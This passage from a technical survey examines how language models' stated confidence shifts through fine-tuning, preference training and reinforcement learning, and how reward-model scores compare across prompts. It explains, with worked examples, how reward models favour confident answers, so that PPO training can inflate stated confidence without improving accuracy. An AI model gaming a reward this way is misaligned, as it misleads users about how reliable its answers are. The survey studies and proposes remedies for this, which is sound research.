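However, each model answered only 15 questions, and Claude's result comes almost entirely from the five open-ended ones, where its confidence fell by 9.4 points. On factual questions, every model's confidence started close to 100% and did not change. The paper also does not make clear how it measured confidence at both the first and last turns. The one follow-up prompt about confidence appeared once per conversation, at a random position, and did not ask for a number.

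Harshavardhan also reports that long conversations disrupt calibration, but the control sessions cast doubt on this. Gemini's ECE fell from 0.327 in the first session to 0.005 in the second, even though separate sessions share no memory. If Gemini stated nearly 100% confidence every time, marking all five open-ended answers wrong would produce an ECE of about one-third, and accepting them would bring it close to zero. Those questions had no single correct answer, so a change in how the study scored them between sessions is a more likely explanation than a change in Gemini's calibration.

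## Confidence scores through fine-tuning and reinforcement learning

A model's stated confidence can change with the prompt or the scale. It can also change with training, even when the question and prompt stay the same, because training changes the model itself. *Confident in a Confidence Score* (2026) gives an example in which a model correctly answered that lightning can strike twice in the same place, with a confidence score of 0.39. After further training, it answered that lightning never does, with a score of 0.70.

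Developers usually train a model in several stages. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to imitate example answers. Preference training then adjusts it towards answers that people or a reward model prefer. Many recent models also go through reinforcement learning on problems whose answers a program can check, such as maths and coding. A confidence cut-off set before one of these stages may not work after it.

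### The prediction-rejection ratio

The study with the lightning example compared confidence scores before and after supervised fine-tuning. One of its tasks was translation, where an answer can be partly right. ECE and AUROC require each answer to be marked right or wrong, so the study used the prediction-rejection ratio (PRR).

To calculate it, reject the answers one at a time, starting with the least confident, and record the average quality of the remaining answers at each step. Plotting these averages gives a curve, and the area under it is A_conf. The ratio compares this area with two others, one for rejecting answers at random and one for an oracle that always rejects the worst remaining answer:

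PRR = (A_conf − A_random) / (A_oracle − A_random)

A PRR of 1 means the confidence scores rank the answers as well as the oracle. Random scores get 0, and a negative value is worse than random.

Suppose three answers have qualities of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.3. Random rejection leaves the average at 0.6. The oracle rejects the 0.3 and then the 0.6, so the average rises from 0.6 to 0.75 to 0.9, with a mean of 0.75. If the confidence scores swap the two worst answers, the averages are 0.6, 0.6 and 0.9, with a mean of 0.70. That is a gain of 0.10 over random rejection, compared with the oracle's 0.15, so the PRR is 0.67. If the scores swap the two best answers instead, the averages are 0.6, 0.75 and 0.6, and the PRR is 0.33. Mistakes among the most confident answers lower the PRR more, which is appropriate for a system that keeps only those answers.

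PRR measures discrimination, although the study calls it a measure of calibration. Like AUROC, it depends only on the order of the scores, so it can stay the same when the scores shift enough to make a fixed cut-off unreliable.

### Before and after supervised fine-tuning

The study fine-tuned six models, from the small BART and Flan-T5 to the 14-billion-parameter Qwen2.5, on translating English into Afrikaans, answering questions about a passage and solving school maths problems. For each model and task, the researchers calculated 12 confidence measures. Some use token probabilities, and others measure how well several outputs agree when dropout varies them by randomly switching off parts of the network. Three combine both.

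After fine-tuning, PRR worsened in 112 of the 216 combinations of task, model and measure (43 significantly) and improved in the other 104 (47 significantly). The study concludes that nobody can predict from the original model whether PRR will improve or worsen.

The even split is partly an artefact, because some of the 12 measures, such as entropy, go up when the model is less sure, and the study did not reverse their signs. For those measures, a real improvement counts as a decline. On question answering, for example, the PRR of BART's average token probability rose by 0.626, while the PRR of its average token entropy, which measures nearly the same thing in reverse, fell by 0.638. The results for average token probability alone are more regular than the totals suggest. Its PRR improved for all six models on question answering and for five on translation, but got worse for four on maths.

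The size of the changes is also uncertain, because another table in the paper gives the PRR of BART's average token probability on question answering as 0.064 before fine-tuning and 0.345 after, a rise of 0.281 rather than 0.626.

Most of the significant changes came early. Before fine-tuning, the models were not really attempting the tasks, so their confidence scores meant little. Between the first epoch (one pass through the training data) and the end of training, the PRR got worse in 110 combinations, but only two of these declines were significant.

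The PRR could still fall by as much as 0.290 from one epoch to the next. The sign problem doesn't explain this, because a measure with the correct sign, the ratio between the probabilities of the top output and a lower-ranked one, fell by up to 0.279. But these are the largest of nine changes in each run, so chance probably inflates them. The number of training examples also made a significant difference in 31 combinations, and in 13 when every run had the same number of training steps. A team should therefore test the exact checkpoint it plans to deploy.

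### How the two kinds of score drift

Average token probability tended to rise even when the answers got worse. For Llama 3.1 8B on question answering, 51% of answers rose in score but fell in quality between the first epoch and the end of training, while 12% did the reverse. Five of the six models, all except Flan-T5, leaned towards overconfidence. Fine-tuning may raise the probability of any output that resembles the training data, whether or not it is right. On question answering and maths, the scores were related to a question's similarity to the training set, and the effect was small but significant.

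The study reports that scores based on agreement between samples drifted the opposite way, often falling as answer quality rose. However, this score is a variance, which grows when the samples disagree. If the researchers did not reverse its sign here either, a falling score means that the samples agreed more as the answers improved, as a good confidence measure should show. The evidence for overconfidence in token probabilities is therefore stronger than the evidence for underconfidence in agreement scores.

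In a further test on questions that invite popular misconceptions, the AUROC fell in 35 of 72 combinations. With average token probability, Qwen's AUROC dropped from 0.69 to 0.55, which is close to guessing. The other models' AUROCs had little room to fall, since none had exceeded 0.57 before.

### Instruction tuning in other languages

Instruction tuning is supervised fine-tuning on a broad mix of requests and good answers, which turns a raw language model into an assistant. Most of the examples are in English or other widely used languages. *Investigating the Multilingual Calibration Effects of Language Model Instruction-Tuning* (Huang, Lu and colleagues, 2026) tests how this tuning affects how well models' confidence matches their accuracy on multiple-choice questions in up to 42 languages. Each model's confidence was taken from the probabilities it gave the answer options.

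In Yoruba, which did not appear in the tuning data, the models became more confident but no more accurate. Across all 42 languages, tuning Gemma2-2B on one set of instructions raised its accuracy from 32.6% to 37.2%, but its expected calibration error (ECE) also rose, from 0.051 to 0.317. ECE rose less in Llama 3.1 8B, from 0.023 to about 0.07, and fell slightly in Mistral-7B on a second test with 29 languages.

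Label smoothing, a small change to the training, removed most of the damage. Ordinary training pushes the model to assign 100% probability to the next token of the example answer. Label smoothing lowers that target to about 90% and spreads the rest evenly over the vocabulary. With this change, Gemma2-2B had an ECE of 0.044 and an accuracy of 37.0%. The method needs no training data in the affected languages.

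Raising a model's confidence can improve its calibration if the model starts out underconfident. In *Are You Sure You're Sure?*, Proskurina, Kumar and Komolafe (2026) compared three base models with their instruction-tuned versions on three sets of questions. On school science, both versions of Llama 3.1 8B got 82.2% right, but average stated confidence rose from 49.2% to 90.4%. The tuned model was much better calibrated, with an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.085, down from 0.330. A rule that sent answers with confidence below 80% to a human would still have to change, because the tuned model would trigger it far less often.

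Stated confidence became better calibrated in six of the nine comparisons, while token probabilities became worse calibrated in all nine. Measuring one therefore does not show how training changed the other. Released instruction-tuned models have often had preference training as well, so these comparisons do not show which stage caused the changes.

### Reward models that favour confident answers

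Early evidence on preference training concerned token probabilities. Saurav Kadavath and colleagues at Anthropic in 2022, and OpenAI in its 2023 report on GPT-4, found that this training damaged the calibration of those probabilities. Katherine Tian and colleagues found in 2023 that stated confidence was often better calibrated than token probabilities in large chat models trained this way. This did not hold for the smaller models that Proskurina and colleagues tested, where stated confidence had a higher expected calibration error (ECE) than token probabilities in eight of the nine tuned cases and the same ECE in the other.

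Leng, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs*, found a reason why preference training could also inflate stated confidence. They took pairs of answers, one preferred by people and one rejected, and added a random confidence score to each, either high (7 to 10) or low (0 to 3). Reward models consistently favoured the high-confidence version of the same answer, even if people had rejected that answer. When the better answer had a low score and the worse one a high score, the reward models picked the worse answer much more often than they did without the scores.

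Preference training with PPO, a common reinforcement learning algorithm, adjusts a model to get higher reward scores. If the reward model gives higher scores to more confident responses, the language model can raise its reward by stating more confidence without improving its answers. Leng and colleagues showed this fairly directly when they trained Llama 3 8B using an ordinary reward model and prompts that requested a confidence score. On a test of everyday knowledge, the model got 22.5% of questions wrong, with an ECE of 0.222 and an AUROC of 0.51. A model with the same error rate that always stated full confidence would have nearly the same ECE and AUROC.

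Ordinary PPO, whose prompts did not ask for confidence, had a milder effect. It moved stated confidence towards the top of the scale, but Llama's expected calibration error (ECE) was lower than before training in nine of twelve comparisons, often because accuracy had improved.

Leng and colleagues tried two remedies. The first trains the reward model further, so that it favours high confidence on preferred answers and low confidence on rejected ones. The second leaves the reward model alone and changes the reward during PPO:

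r = r̂ + 2 × (r̂ − r̄) × (s − 0.5)

Here r̂ is the reward for the answer without its confidence score, r̄ is a running average of past rewards, and s is the stated confidence between 0 and 1. Suppose the running average is 1. If an answer's reward is 2, a confidence of 0.9 raises it to 2.8 and a confidence of 0.1 lowers it to 1.2. If the answer's reward is 0, a confidence of 0.9 lowers it to −0.8 and a confidence of 0.1 raises it to 0.8. High confidence therefore increases the reward only for answers that score above the running average. This comparison with the average assumes that rewards from different prompts are comparable, which standard reward-model training doesn't guarantee.

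On the everyday-knowledge test, the ECE was 0.173 after ordinary PPO, 0.121 with the first remedy and 0.046 with the second. Accuracy stayed between 76% and 77%. The second remedy corrected the general level of confidence, but the AUROC barely changed, remaining at 0.58, so the confidence scores were no better at separating right answers from wrong ones. Neither remedy needed labels showing which answers were correct.

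### Training on checkable answers

When a program can check the final answer, developers often train a model without a separate reward model. They have the model attempt each problem several times, give a reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and make the successful attempts more likely. *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence* (Ma, Wen and colleagues, 2026) reports the results of training Qwen3-8B this way on maths. The model's average confidence, calculated from token probabilities, rose from about 0.88 to above 0.98, and the variance of its confidence fell from 0.006 to about 0.001.

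Positive calibration error measures overconfidence. It works like ECE but counts only the bins where confidence exceeds accuracy. It rose from 0.312 to 0.362 after training. Ordinary ECE fell from 0.311 to 0.248 because accuracy improved from 49.0% to 60.4%, so judging by ECE alone, training would have seemed to make the confidence more reliable. By contrast, the positive calibration error of the model's stated confidence fell from 0.426 to 0.363.

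The calibration of stated confidence tends to worsen on subjects outside the training. *RL-ARC* (Lee and Lee, 2026) trained three models on maths with a right-or-wrong reward, then tested them on maths and on other tasks, mostly factual and multi-step reasoning questions. The table shows the ECE of their stated confidence.

| | Maths, before | Maths, after | Other tasks, before | Other tasks, after |
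|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 0.42 | 0.32 | 0.34 | 0.48 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.54 | 0.40 | 0.49 | 0.50 |
| Llama 8B (DeepSeek-R1 distilled) | 0.63 | 0.35 | 0.44 | 0.53 |

On maths, accuracy rose, which narrowed the gap between confidence and accuracy. On the other tasks, Qwen3-8B's accuracy fell from 51.4% to 47.2%, but its confidence did not fall with it. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* reports the same pattern for Qwen3-8B, with expected calibration error (ECE) falling from 0.34 to 0.32 on maths and rising from 0.47 to 0.52 elsewhere. A team that checked calibration only on the kind of problem used in training would not see that it had worsened on other tasks.

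### Why honest confidence needs its own reward

If a model has a 70% chance of being right, a reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one averages 0.70 whether the model states 50% confidence or 100%. The reward therefore gives the model no incentive to state 70%.

Now subtract a Brier penalty, where c is the stated confidence and z is the outcome (1 or 0):

reward = z − (c − z)²

If the chance of being right is p, the average penalty is

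p(1 − c)² + (1 − p)c² = p(1 − p) + (c − p)²

The first term on the right does not depend on c, and the second is zero only when c = p, so stating p honestly gives the highest average reward. Statisticians call a rule with this property a strictly proper scoring rule. The table gives the average rewards for p = 0.7.

| Stated confidence | Right-or-wrong reward | Reward with Brier penalty |
|---|---|---|
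| 50% | 0.70 | 0.45 |
| 70% | 0.70 | 0.49 |
| 90% | 0.70 | 0.45 |
| 100% | 0.70 | 0.40 |

The absolute difference |c − z| is a penalty that lacks this property. Its average is 0.7(1 − c) + 0.3c = 0.7 − 0.4c, which is lowest at c = 1, so the model would do best by claiming certainty.

The Brier penalty also can't be the whole reward, because a model could avoid it completely by giving an obviously wrong answer with 0% confidence. Adding z prevents this. When the stated confidence equals p, the chance of being right, the average reward is p − p(1 − p) = p², which rises with p.

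### The cost in accuracy

RLCR, a method that Mehul Damani and colleagues published in 2025, uses this combined reward. Three later studies compared it with right-or-wrong training on maths problems.

| Study | Model | Accuracy, right-or-wrong | Accuracy, RLCR | ECE, right-or-wrong | ECE, RLCR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ma and colleagues | Qwen3-8B | 57.4% | 56.5% | 0.37 | 0.14 |
| Lee and Lee | Qwen3-8B | 66.6% | 66.0% | 0.32 | 0.16 |
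| Lee and Lee | Qwen2.5-7B | 56.9% | 54.8% | 0.40 | 0.22 |
| Lee and Lee | Llama 8B | 59.5% | 52.1% | 0.35 | 0.29 |
| *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* | Qwen3-8B | 64.2% | 65.3% | 0.32 | 0.14 |

RLCR lowered ECE every time. It usually reduced accuracy only slightly, but Llama lost more than seven points. Ma and colleagues emphasise a drop from 40.0% to 32.8% on the 2024 AIME, a difficult maths competition, but this amounts to only about two of the test's 30 problems. On Lee and Lee's non-maths tasks, Qwen3-8B was more accurate after RLCR (51.0%) than after right-or-wrong training (47.2%).

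Ma and colleagues offer a mathematical explanation for the losses. If right answers tend to come with higher confidence, a training step that makes right answers more likely also raises average confidence. Calibrating an overconfident model requires lowering its confidence, so the two goals conflict. But the proof does not account for how better accuracy also narrows the gap between accuracy and confidence, so it probably overstates the conflict.

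DCPO trains for accuracy and calibration separately. The model writes its answer first, then its confidence. Training rewards the answer tokens for correctness and gives the confidence tokens a separate reward. Averaged over five maths tests, DCPO reached 60.8% accuracy with an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.128. Without the separation, accuracy fell to 57.3% and ECE rose to 0.258.

DCPO trains the model's stated confidence towards a weighted average of the attempt's outcome and the share of attempts at the same problem that succeeded. If 70% succeed and the weights are equal, the target is 0.85 for a right answer and 0.35 for a wrong one. DCPO penalises the absolute distance from this target, so a model that can't tell its right answers from its wrong ones does best by stating 85%. With a squared penalty, it would do best by stating 70%. The absolute penalty lacks the guarantee of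 a proper scoring rule, but DCPO's low ECE shows that it need not cause serious overconfidence in practice.

Lee and Lee's method, RL-ARC, also departs from a proper scoring rule, but it rewards the model for understating its confidence. The model states its confidence in its reasoning as well as in its answer. After a right answer, the reward falls if the two confidences differ. After a wrong answer, it falls if confidence in the reasoning was high. If both extra penalties had a weight of 1, a model with a 70% chance of being right would do best by stating about 58% confidence in its answer. This may help on unfamiliar tasks, where models are usually overconfident. Qwen3-8B's ECE outside maths was 0.17 with RL-ARC and 0.22 with RLCR. On maths, Llama regained most of the accuracy it had lost with RLCR, reaching 56.7%.

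### Confidence values the model rarely tries

Even with a proper scoring rule, a model can learn only from the numbers it states. *On the Pitfalls* attributes the persistent bunching of confidence scores to this limit. The size of the training update for each number is the probability of stating it multiplied by the difference between its expected reward and the average. If two numbers offer the same improvement in reward, a number the model states 1% of the time gets one-fortieth of the update of a number it states 40% of the time. Before reinforcement learning, fewer than 5% of the responses in that study had a confidence below 50%.

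After RLCR training, the model still adjusted its confidence too little for difficulty. Its accuracy was 39.1% lower on a harder set of maths problems than on an easier one, but its average confidence was only 9.7% lower. The paper's remedy, CalibSFT, adds supervised fine-tuning before reinforcement learning. The model answers each question 50 times, and the researchers give each response a confidence target halfway between its own correctness and the model's success rate on that question. They then choose equal numbers of responses for each target, so the model trains on low, middling and high confidence equally often. It learns confidence from all the chosen responses but reasoning only from the correct ones.

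This extra stage improved ECE and AUROC for all five calibration methods tested, on maths and on other tasks. With RLCR, ECE fell from 0.14 to 0.09 on maths and from 0.31 to 0.18 on other tasks. Average accuracy across the five methods rose by one to two points. Supervised fine-tuning alone was less successful because it improved ECE but reduced AUROC outside maths from 0.66 to 0.61.

*Beyond Verbalized Confidence* (Fan, Gao and colleagues, 2026) calculates confidence from the probabilities of two reserved tokens, one for high confidence and one for low, instead of having the model write a number. The confidence is the high token's share of their combined probability. If the model's raw score for the high token exceeds the other by 0.85, the confidence is 1 / (1 + e^(−0.85)), or 70%. Training can adjust this value directly and in small steps, whereas it gets feedback on a written number only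 when the model happens to choose that number.

A written confidence score is also penalised more if it varies between attempts. If a model states 60% half the time and 80% the other half, its average Brier penalty is 0.01 higher than if it always stated 70%. Fan and colleagues report that their method had the best accuracy and calibration of those they compared on maths and coding, but it needs access to token probabilities.

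### Estimating confidence with a separate model

A team can also train a second model to predict whether the first model's answers are right. This leaves the first model's accuracy unchanged, but the results vary. In Lee and Lee's comparison, a separate estimator for Qwen3-8B matched RL-ARC's AUROC of 0.83 on maths, with an ECE of 0.20 compared with RL-ARC's 0.15. On other tasks, its AUROC was only 0.57, compared with 0.69 for RL-ARC. Ma and colleagues' simpler estimator, based on statistics of the token probabilities, had an average AUROC of 0.575 even on maths. These estimators learn from one version of the model, so a team that continues training the model has to test them again on labelled answers from the new version.

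## Reward-model scores compared across prompts

The usual way of training reward models does not guarantee that a reward of 2 means about the same for a cooking question as for a coding question. One remedy for inflated confidence that Leng and colleagues tried works only if rewards are comparable across prompts in this way. Developers rely on the same assumption when they score a large pool of responses with a reward model and keep the top 30% as training data.

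### A free constant for every prompt

Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published their model of paired comparisons in 1952. As *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) presents it, each item i has a positive strength pᵢ, and a judge prefers i to j with probability pᵢ / (pᵢ + pⱼ). Writing each strength as p = eʳ and dividing the numerator and denominator by pᵢ gives σ(rᵢ − rⱼ), where σ is the logistic function.

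For a reward model, the two items are a preferred response y⁺ and a rejected response y⁻ to the same prompt x. Training minimises

loss = −log σ(r(x, y⁺) − r(x, y⁻))

which Zhao describes as logistic regression on reward differences. Adding an amount c(x) to every score for prompt x leaves the difference, and therefore the loss, unchanged, so no quantity of such comparisons can determine c(x).

The problem is much smaller when the Bradley-Terry model ranks competitors that are compared with one another. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (Sun, Shen and Ton, 2024) gives the example of a public chatbot ranking with 130 language models and 1.7 million comparisons. Chains of comparisons link all the chatbots, so only one arbitrary constant remains, and it shifts every score equally. Ordinary reward-model training never compares responses to different prompts,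 so each prompt's scores have their own arbitrary constant. The paper argues for also asking annotators to compare responses across prompts, which would link these scores.

To illustrate the constant's effect, suppose prompts P and Q have two responses each, and human raters have marked all four.

| | Human rating | Score | Score after adding 3 to Q |
|---|---|---|---|
| P, first response | 4 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
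| P, second response | 3 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Q, first response | 2 | 0.5 | 3.5 |
| Q, second response | 1 | −0.5 | 2.5 |

In both columns, the first response to each prompt scores 1 higher than the second, so the model gives it a 73% chance of being preferred, and the loss is 0.31 per pair. But shifting both of one prompt's scores by the same amount changes the order of the pool. Someone who keeps the two highest scores from the pool gets both of P's responses from the first column and both of Q's from the second, and the average human rating of the selected pair falls from 3.5 to 1.5.

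### Which uses are at risk

Picking the best of several responses to one prompt is safe, because the prompt's constant shifts all their scores equally. Comparing two language models on the same prompts with the same reward model is also safe. Benchmarks such as RewardBench also compare responses within a prompt, so a reward model could get a perfect result there even if its constants varied widely between prompts. Those differences can distort selection when someone keeps the top-scoring share of a pool of responses to different prompts, or accepts every response above a fixed score.

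Reinforcement learning is partly protected from a shift c(x) that is the same for every response to a prompt x. The standard method rewards high scores and penalises drift from the original model. Its ideal solution gives each response y a probability proportional to π₀(y|x) × e^(r(x,y)/γ), where π₀ is the original model, r is the reward-model score and γ is the strength of the penalty. Adding c(x) to the score multiplies the weight of every response to that prompt by the same factor, which cancels when the probabilities are scaled to sum to 1.

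Wang, Nagpal and colleagues (2024) point out in *Transforming and Combining Rewards for Aligning Large Language Models* that this protection ends if the developer applies a curved function to the reward. One such function, log σ(r), makes further improvements to an already good response count for less. With the original scores, moving from Q's second response to its first raises log σ(r) by 0.50. If 3 is added to both scores, the same improvement raises it by only 0.05. Wang and colleagues therefore subtract the score of a reference response to the same prompt before applying the function.

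### The constant is not random in practice

The loss permits any constant, but a trained network produces a particular one. Hasanaliyev, Alberti and colleagues (2026), in *Expected Reward Prediction, with Applications to Model Routing*, tested whether this constant follows a pattern. They took 4,000 prompts, sampled 32 responses to each from five language models, and averaged the reward scores for each model and prompt. They then used a linear model to predict these averages from an embedding of the prompt, a list of numbers that represents its text.

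For one reward model from the OpenAssistant project, the predictions explained 46–59% of the variance on new prompts and 19–34% within maths questions alone. Hasanaliyev and colleagues suggest that reward models may learn a shared scale because they start as pretrained language models and are trained on many prompts with only a few responses each. Refusals, which may get low scores whatever the prompt, could also help put scores for different prompts on the same scale.

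A predictable constant may not be useful. For example, if a reward model gave every answer to a coding question two extra points, that constant would be easy to predict. The averages also mix the constant with real differences in how well a language model answers each prompt. The paper's application, sending each prompt to the most suitable language model, doesn't show whether the constant is useful, because it compares models on one prompt at a time and the constant cancels out.

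### Measuring the quality of a selected set

Modrzejewski and Radzikowski (2026), in *Poolwise*, tested usefulness directly. Their protocol pools the responses to many prompts, keeps the K with the highest scores, and averages an outside measure of quality over the selected set S:

U = (1 / K) × Σ uᵢ, summed over the responses i in S

Here uᵢ is usually a human rating withheld from the reward model. In the example above, U is 3.5 with the original scores and 1.5 after the shift. The protocol separately reports pair accuracy, which is the share of pairs that the model puts in the right order, counting only pairs of responses to the same prompt that have different ratings.

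The main test used 378 prompts from HelpSteer, a public dataset in which annotators rated responses for helpfulness from 0 to 4. Each prompt had four responses, and the test selected 454 responses, 30% of the pool. A random selection would have an average helpfulness rating of 2.83, and selecting by the human ratings themselves would give 3.73. Selecting by the raw scores of six released reward models with 7 to 8 billion parameters gave averages between 3.20 and 3.33, which is about 41–56% of the possible gain over random selection. The raw scores, even with their offsets, were clearly of some use for comparing responses across prompts.

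### Training with and without the right averages

A reward model can also learn from ratings instead of preferences. In that case the loss does constrain the offset, and Modrzejewski and Radzikowski used this to isolate the offset's effect. For a group of responses to one prompt, let eⱼ be the reward minus the human rating for response j. The mean squared error splits exactly into two parts:

mean of eⱼ² = mean of (eⱼ − ē)² + (r̄ − h̄)²

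The first part measures errors in the spacing of the rewards within the prompt. The second compares the responses' average reward r̄ with their average human rating h̄. If four responses have human ratings of 4, 3, 3 and 2 and the model gives them rewards of 2, 1, 1 and 0, the first part is zero and the second is 4.

The researchers trained three versions of the model. One used both parts, another used averages shuffled between prompts, and the third left out the second part. All three started from the same model and used the same training data, settings and random seeds. The training data contained 5,239 HelpSteer prompts with four responses each, and the test used 1,123 other prompts. The table shows averages over five training runs for two sizes of Qwen3.

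| Averages used in training | Selected helpfulness, 1.7B | Pair accuracy, 1.7B | Selected helpfulness, 0.6B | Pair accuracy, 0.6B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 3.345 | 75.3% | 3.297 | 73.4% |
| Shuffled | 3.234 | 74.7% | 3.175 | 73.7% |
| None | 3.226 | 76.1% | 3.202 | 74.2% |

At 1.7 billion parameters, the version with correct averages selected responses rated 0.118 points higher than those selected by the version without averages (95% interval 0.072 to 0.160). It scored higher in all five pairs of runs. Random selection scored 2.850, so the version with averages improved on random selection by about a third more than the version without them. Yet the version without averages had higher pair accuracy at both sizes, so a team choosing by pair accuracy would have picked the worse model for filtering.

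Some advantage was to be expected, because the test measured the same kind of rating that the correct averages came from. The shuffled version also had a target for the average but did not help, which shows that the averages have to belong to the right prompts.

A second experiment trained the models on 6,667 preference pairs from a later dataset, HelpSteer2, and included an ordinary Bradley–Terry model. At 1.7 billion parameters, the version with correct averages selected a set rated 0.180 points higher than the Bradley–Terry model's set. When the two models chose only the best of four responses to each prompt, the difference was 0.016 points, too small to distinguish from zero. Almost all of the gap therefore appeared only when responses to different prompts were compared with each other.

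The free offset can't explain the whole gap, though, because the version without averages also leaves the offset free, and its selected set averaged 3.162, compared with 3.042 for Bradley–Terry. The researchers also tuned the settings for the version with correct averages and reused them for the versions with shuffled or no averages, which may have favoured the version with correct averages.

### Subtracting each prompt's average

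If every prompt has an unknown constant, the obvious repair is to subtract the prompt's average score. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski did this with separate reference responses, so that no candidate affected its own baseline:

centred score = r(x, y) − average of r(x, z) over the reference responses z

Centring scores on the reference responses for each prompt cancels any offset c(x) that depends only on the prompt, and leaves the order within each prompt unchanged. Each HelpSteer prompt had twelve references, six generated with Qwen3-1.7B and six with Llama-3.2-3B. Centring made the selected set worse for all six reward models.

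| Reward model | Selected responses replaced | Mean rating of those added | Mean rating of those removed | Change in U |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork V2 (Qwen3 8B) | 50% | 2.65 | 3.31 | −0.33 |
| Skywork (Llama 3.1 8B) | 50% | 2.71 | 3.24 | −0.26 |
| Tulu 3 8B | 38% | 2.76 | 3.15 | −0.15 |
| URM 8B | 31% | 2.79 | 3.27 | −0.15 |
| ArmoRM 8B | 28% | 2.84 | 3.30 | −0.13 |
| DPA 7B | 23% | 2.92 | 3.21 | −0.07 |

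The last column is the share replaced multiplied by the difference between the two means. For the first model, that is 0.50 × (2.65 − 3.31) = −0.33. The responses that centring added were about as helpful as random picks from the pool, which averaged 2.83. Centring also lowered helpfulness at every other cut-off the researchers tried, from 10% to 70% of the pool.

In the invented example, subtracting each prompt's average turns the scores into 0.5 and −0.5 for both P and Q. The top two are now the first response to each prompt, with an average human rating of 3. That is better than the 1.5 produced by the misleading shift but worse than the 3.5 from the original scores, which correctly placed both of P's responses above Q's. Centring removes real differences in response quality between prompts along with arbitrary constants, because the two can't be distinguished from the scores alone.

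### What the offset contained

In HelpSteer, about 26% of the variance in human ratings lies between prompts, since some prompts received four good responses and others four poor ones. The reward models' average scores for each prompt correlated with the average human ratings at 0.40 to 0.58. Replacing every prompt with the same generic instruction and rescoring the responses lowered the correlation to between −0.03 and 0.15. The useful part of the offset therefore depended mostly on how the responses fitted their prompts, rather than on general features such as a polished style.

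Centring removed this information. Selecting by centred scores instead of raw scores took 29 to 102 fewer responses from the third of prompts with the best-rated answers, and 28 to 91 more from the third with the worst-rated.

The three models at the top of the table learned from preference pairs, so their training loss did not constrain the offset. They dropped 0.25 points on average, while the three that learned from ratings dropped 0.11. Three models per group are too few to attribute the difference to the training method, but the offsets of the preference-trained models were clearly not arbitrary, so some other part of the training or the pretrained network must have made them meaningful.

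Modrzejewski and Radzikowski also calculated how much each selection would improve if it took the ideal number of responses from each prompt but kept the model's order within each prompt. For the raw scores, the improvement was 0.36 to 0.48 points. Perfecting the order within prompts as well would have added only 0.035 to 0.055 points. Part of the first improvement is unattainable because the calculation treats one annotator's rating of each response as the truth. Even so, when these models filter a pool, their largest losses seem to come from comparing responses across prompts, which ordinary benchmarks don't test.

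The raw offsets were not well calibrated either. Between 45% and 65% of the variance in the models' HelpSteer scores lay between prompts, compared with 26% for the human ratings. To test whether subtracting only part of the average would help, the researchers tried every fraction from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.1, choosing the best on half of the prompts and testing it on the other half. The best fraction was zero in all cases but one, where Tulu 3 did best with 0.1. Formulas that weighted the prompt average and the remainder separately did not clearly improve selected helpfulness, changing it by between −0.011 and +0.018 points.

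Keeping only the top response to each prompt avoids the offset but has a similar drawback. On one half of the HelpSteer prompts, the responses ArmoRM scored highest for each prompt averaged 3.24, while its top 30% of responses pooled across prompts averaged 3.40.

The subtracted average also depends on which model writes the references, so a prompt has no single average score to subtract. For the first Skywork model, the loss was 0.36 points with six references from Qwen, 0.29 with six from Llama and 0.26 with six from Phi-3.5-mini.

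### Summaries, instructions and other scorers

The researchers repeated the test on 500 news articles with eight summaries each, measuring how much of the important content each summary included. Centring lowered the result for five of the six models, by 0.007 to 0.052 on a scale from 0 to 1, though the smallest of these declines could be chance. For ArmoRM, the result changed by +0.003, with an interval from −0.007 to +0.015. ArmoRM's offset therefore seems to have contained little useful information on this task, though the change is not evidence that centring helped.

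On IFEval, a set of instructions that a program can check, centring cut the share of selected responses that complied by 6 to 11 percentage points. The offset was very useful here. All six candidates complied for 218 of the 541 prompts and none did for 54, so for half of the prompts the order of the candidates made no difference, and the only useful decision was whether to draw from those prompts.

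*WildReward* (Peng, Qi and colleagues, 2026) describes a reward model trained to give comparable scores across prompts. Its 186,000 training examples came from real conversations, and a language model had sorted the user's reaction in each into one of four levels, from explicit rejection (1) to explicit satisfaction (4). The reward model's score is the expected level, so a 3.2 has a defined meaning on any prompt. On 948 other examples, it separated satisfied from dissatisfied users much better than several Bradley–Terry models, but it had an advantage because those examples came from the same collection of conversations and the same labelling process as its training data. On HelpSteer, its selected set averaged 3.24, within the range of the six main models, and centring lowered that average by 0.165 points.

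Centring also lowered the results for two closed judges, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Claude Haiku 5.5. The researchers had each judge rate every response ten times and averaged the ratings. The sets selected using raw ratings averaged 3.23 for Sonnet and 3.26 for Haiku, and centring lowered these averages by 0.098 and 0.215. A judge rates on a scale stated in its prompt, so the algebra that leaves a reward model's offset undetermined doesn't apply to it. The loss from centring therefore has more to do with differences in quality between prompts than with how the scorer was trained.

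Noise in the scores does not explain these results. Recomputing three reward models' scores on another type of GPU, at higher numerical precision, gave scores that correlated with the originals at 0.9996 or more. A separate recalculation for all six models on a second GPU type reproduced every loss from centring to within 0.005 points. Rewording the prompts, which can move a judge's ratings considerably, accounted for only 1–5% of the variance in these models' scores. A reward model's offset is therefore a stable property of that model, although a separately trained model may have a different one.

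### Where a per-prompt correction does help

Balashankar, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *InfAlign*, used a stronger correction than centring. They replaced each reward with the share of 100 reference responses to the same prompt that the response beat, so a response that outscored 80 of them got 0.8. This removes differences between prompts in both the offset and the spread of scores. Reinforcement learning with the corrected reward gave a better trade-off between win rate and drift from the original model on helpfulness and harmlessness, and matched the best existing methods on summaries.

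The two findings are compatible because the goals differ. Balashankar and colleagues wanted the trained model to beat the original on each prompt, which does not depend on whether one prompt's responses are better than another's. Someone filtering a pool also needs to compare responses across prompts. A team can choose between raw and corrected scores by computing U for both on a few hundred prompts with human ratings, using the share of responses it plans to keep.

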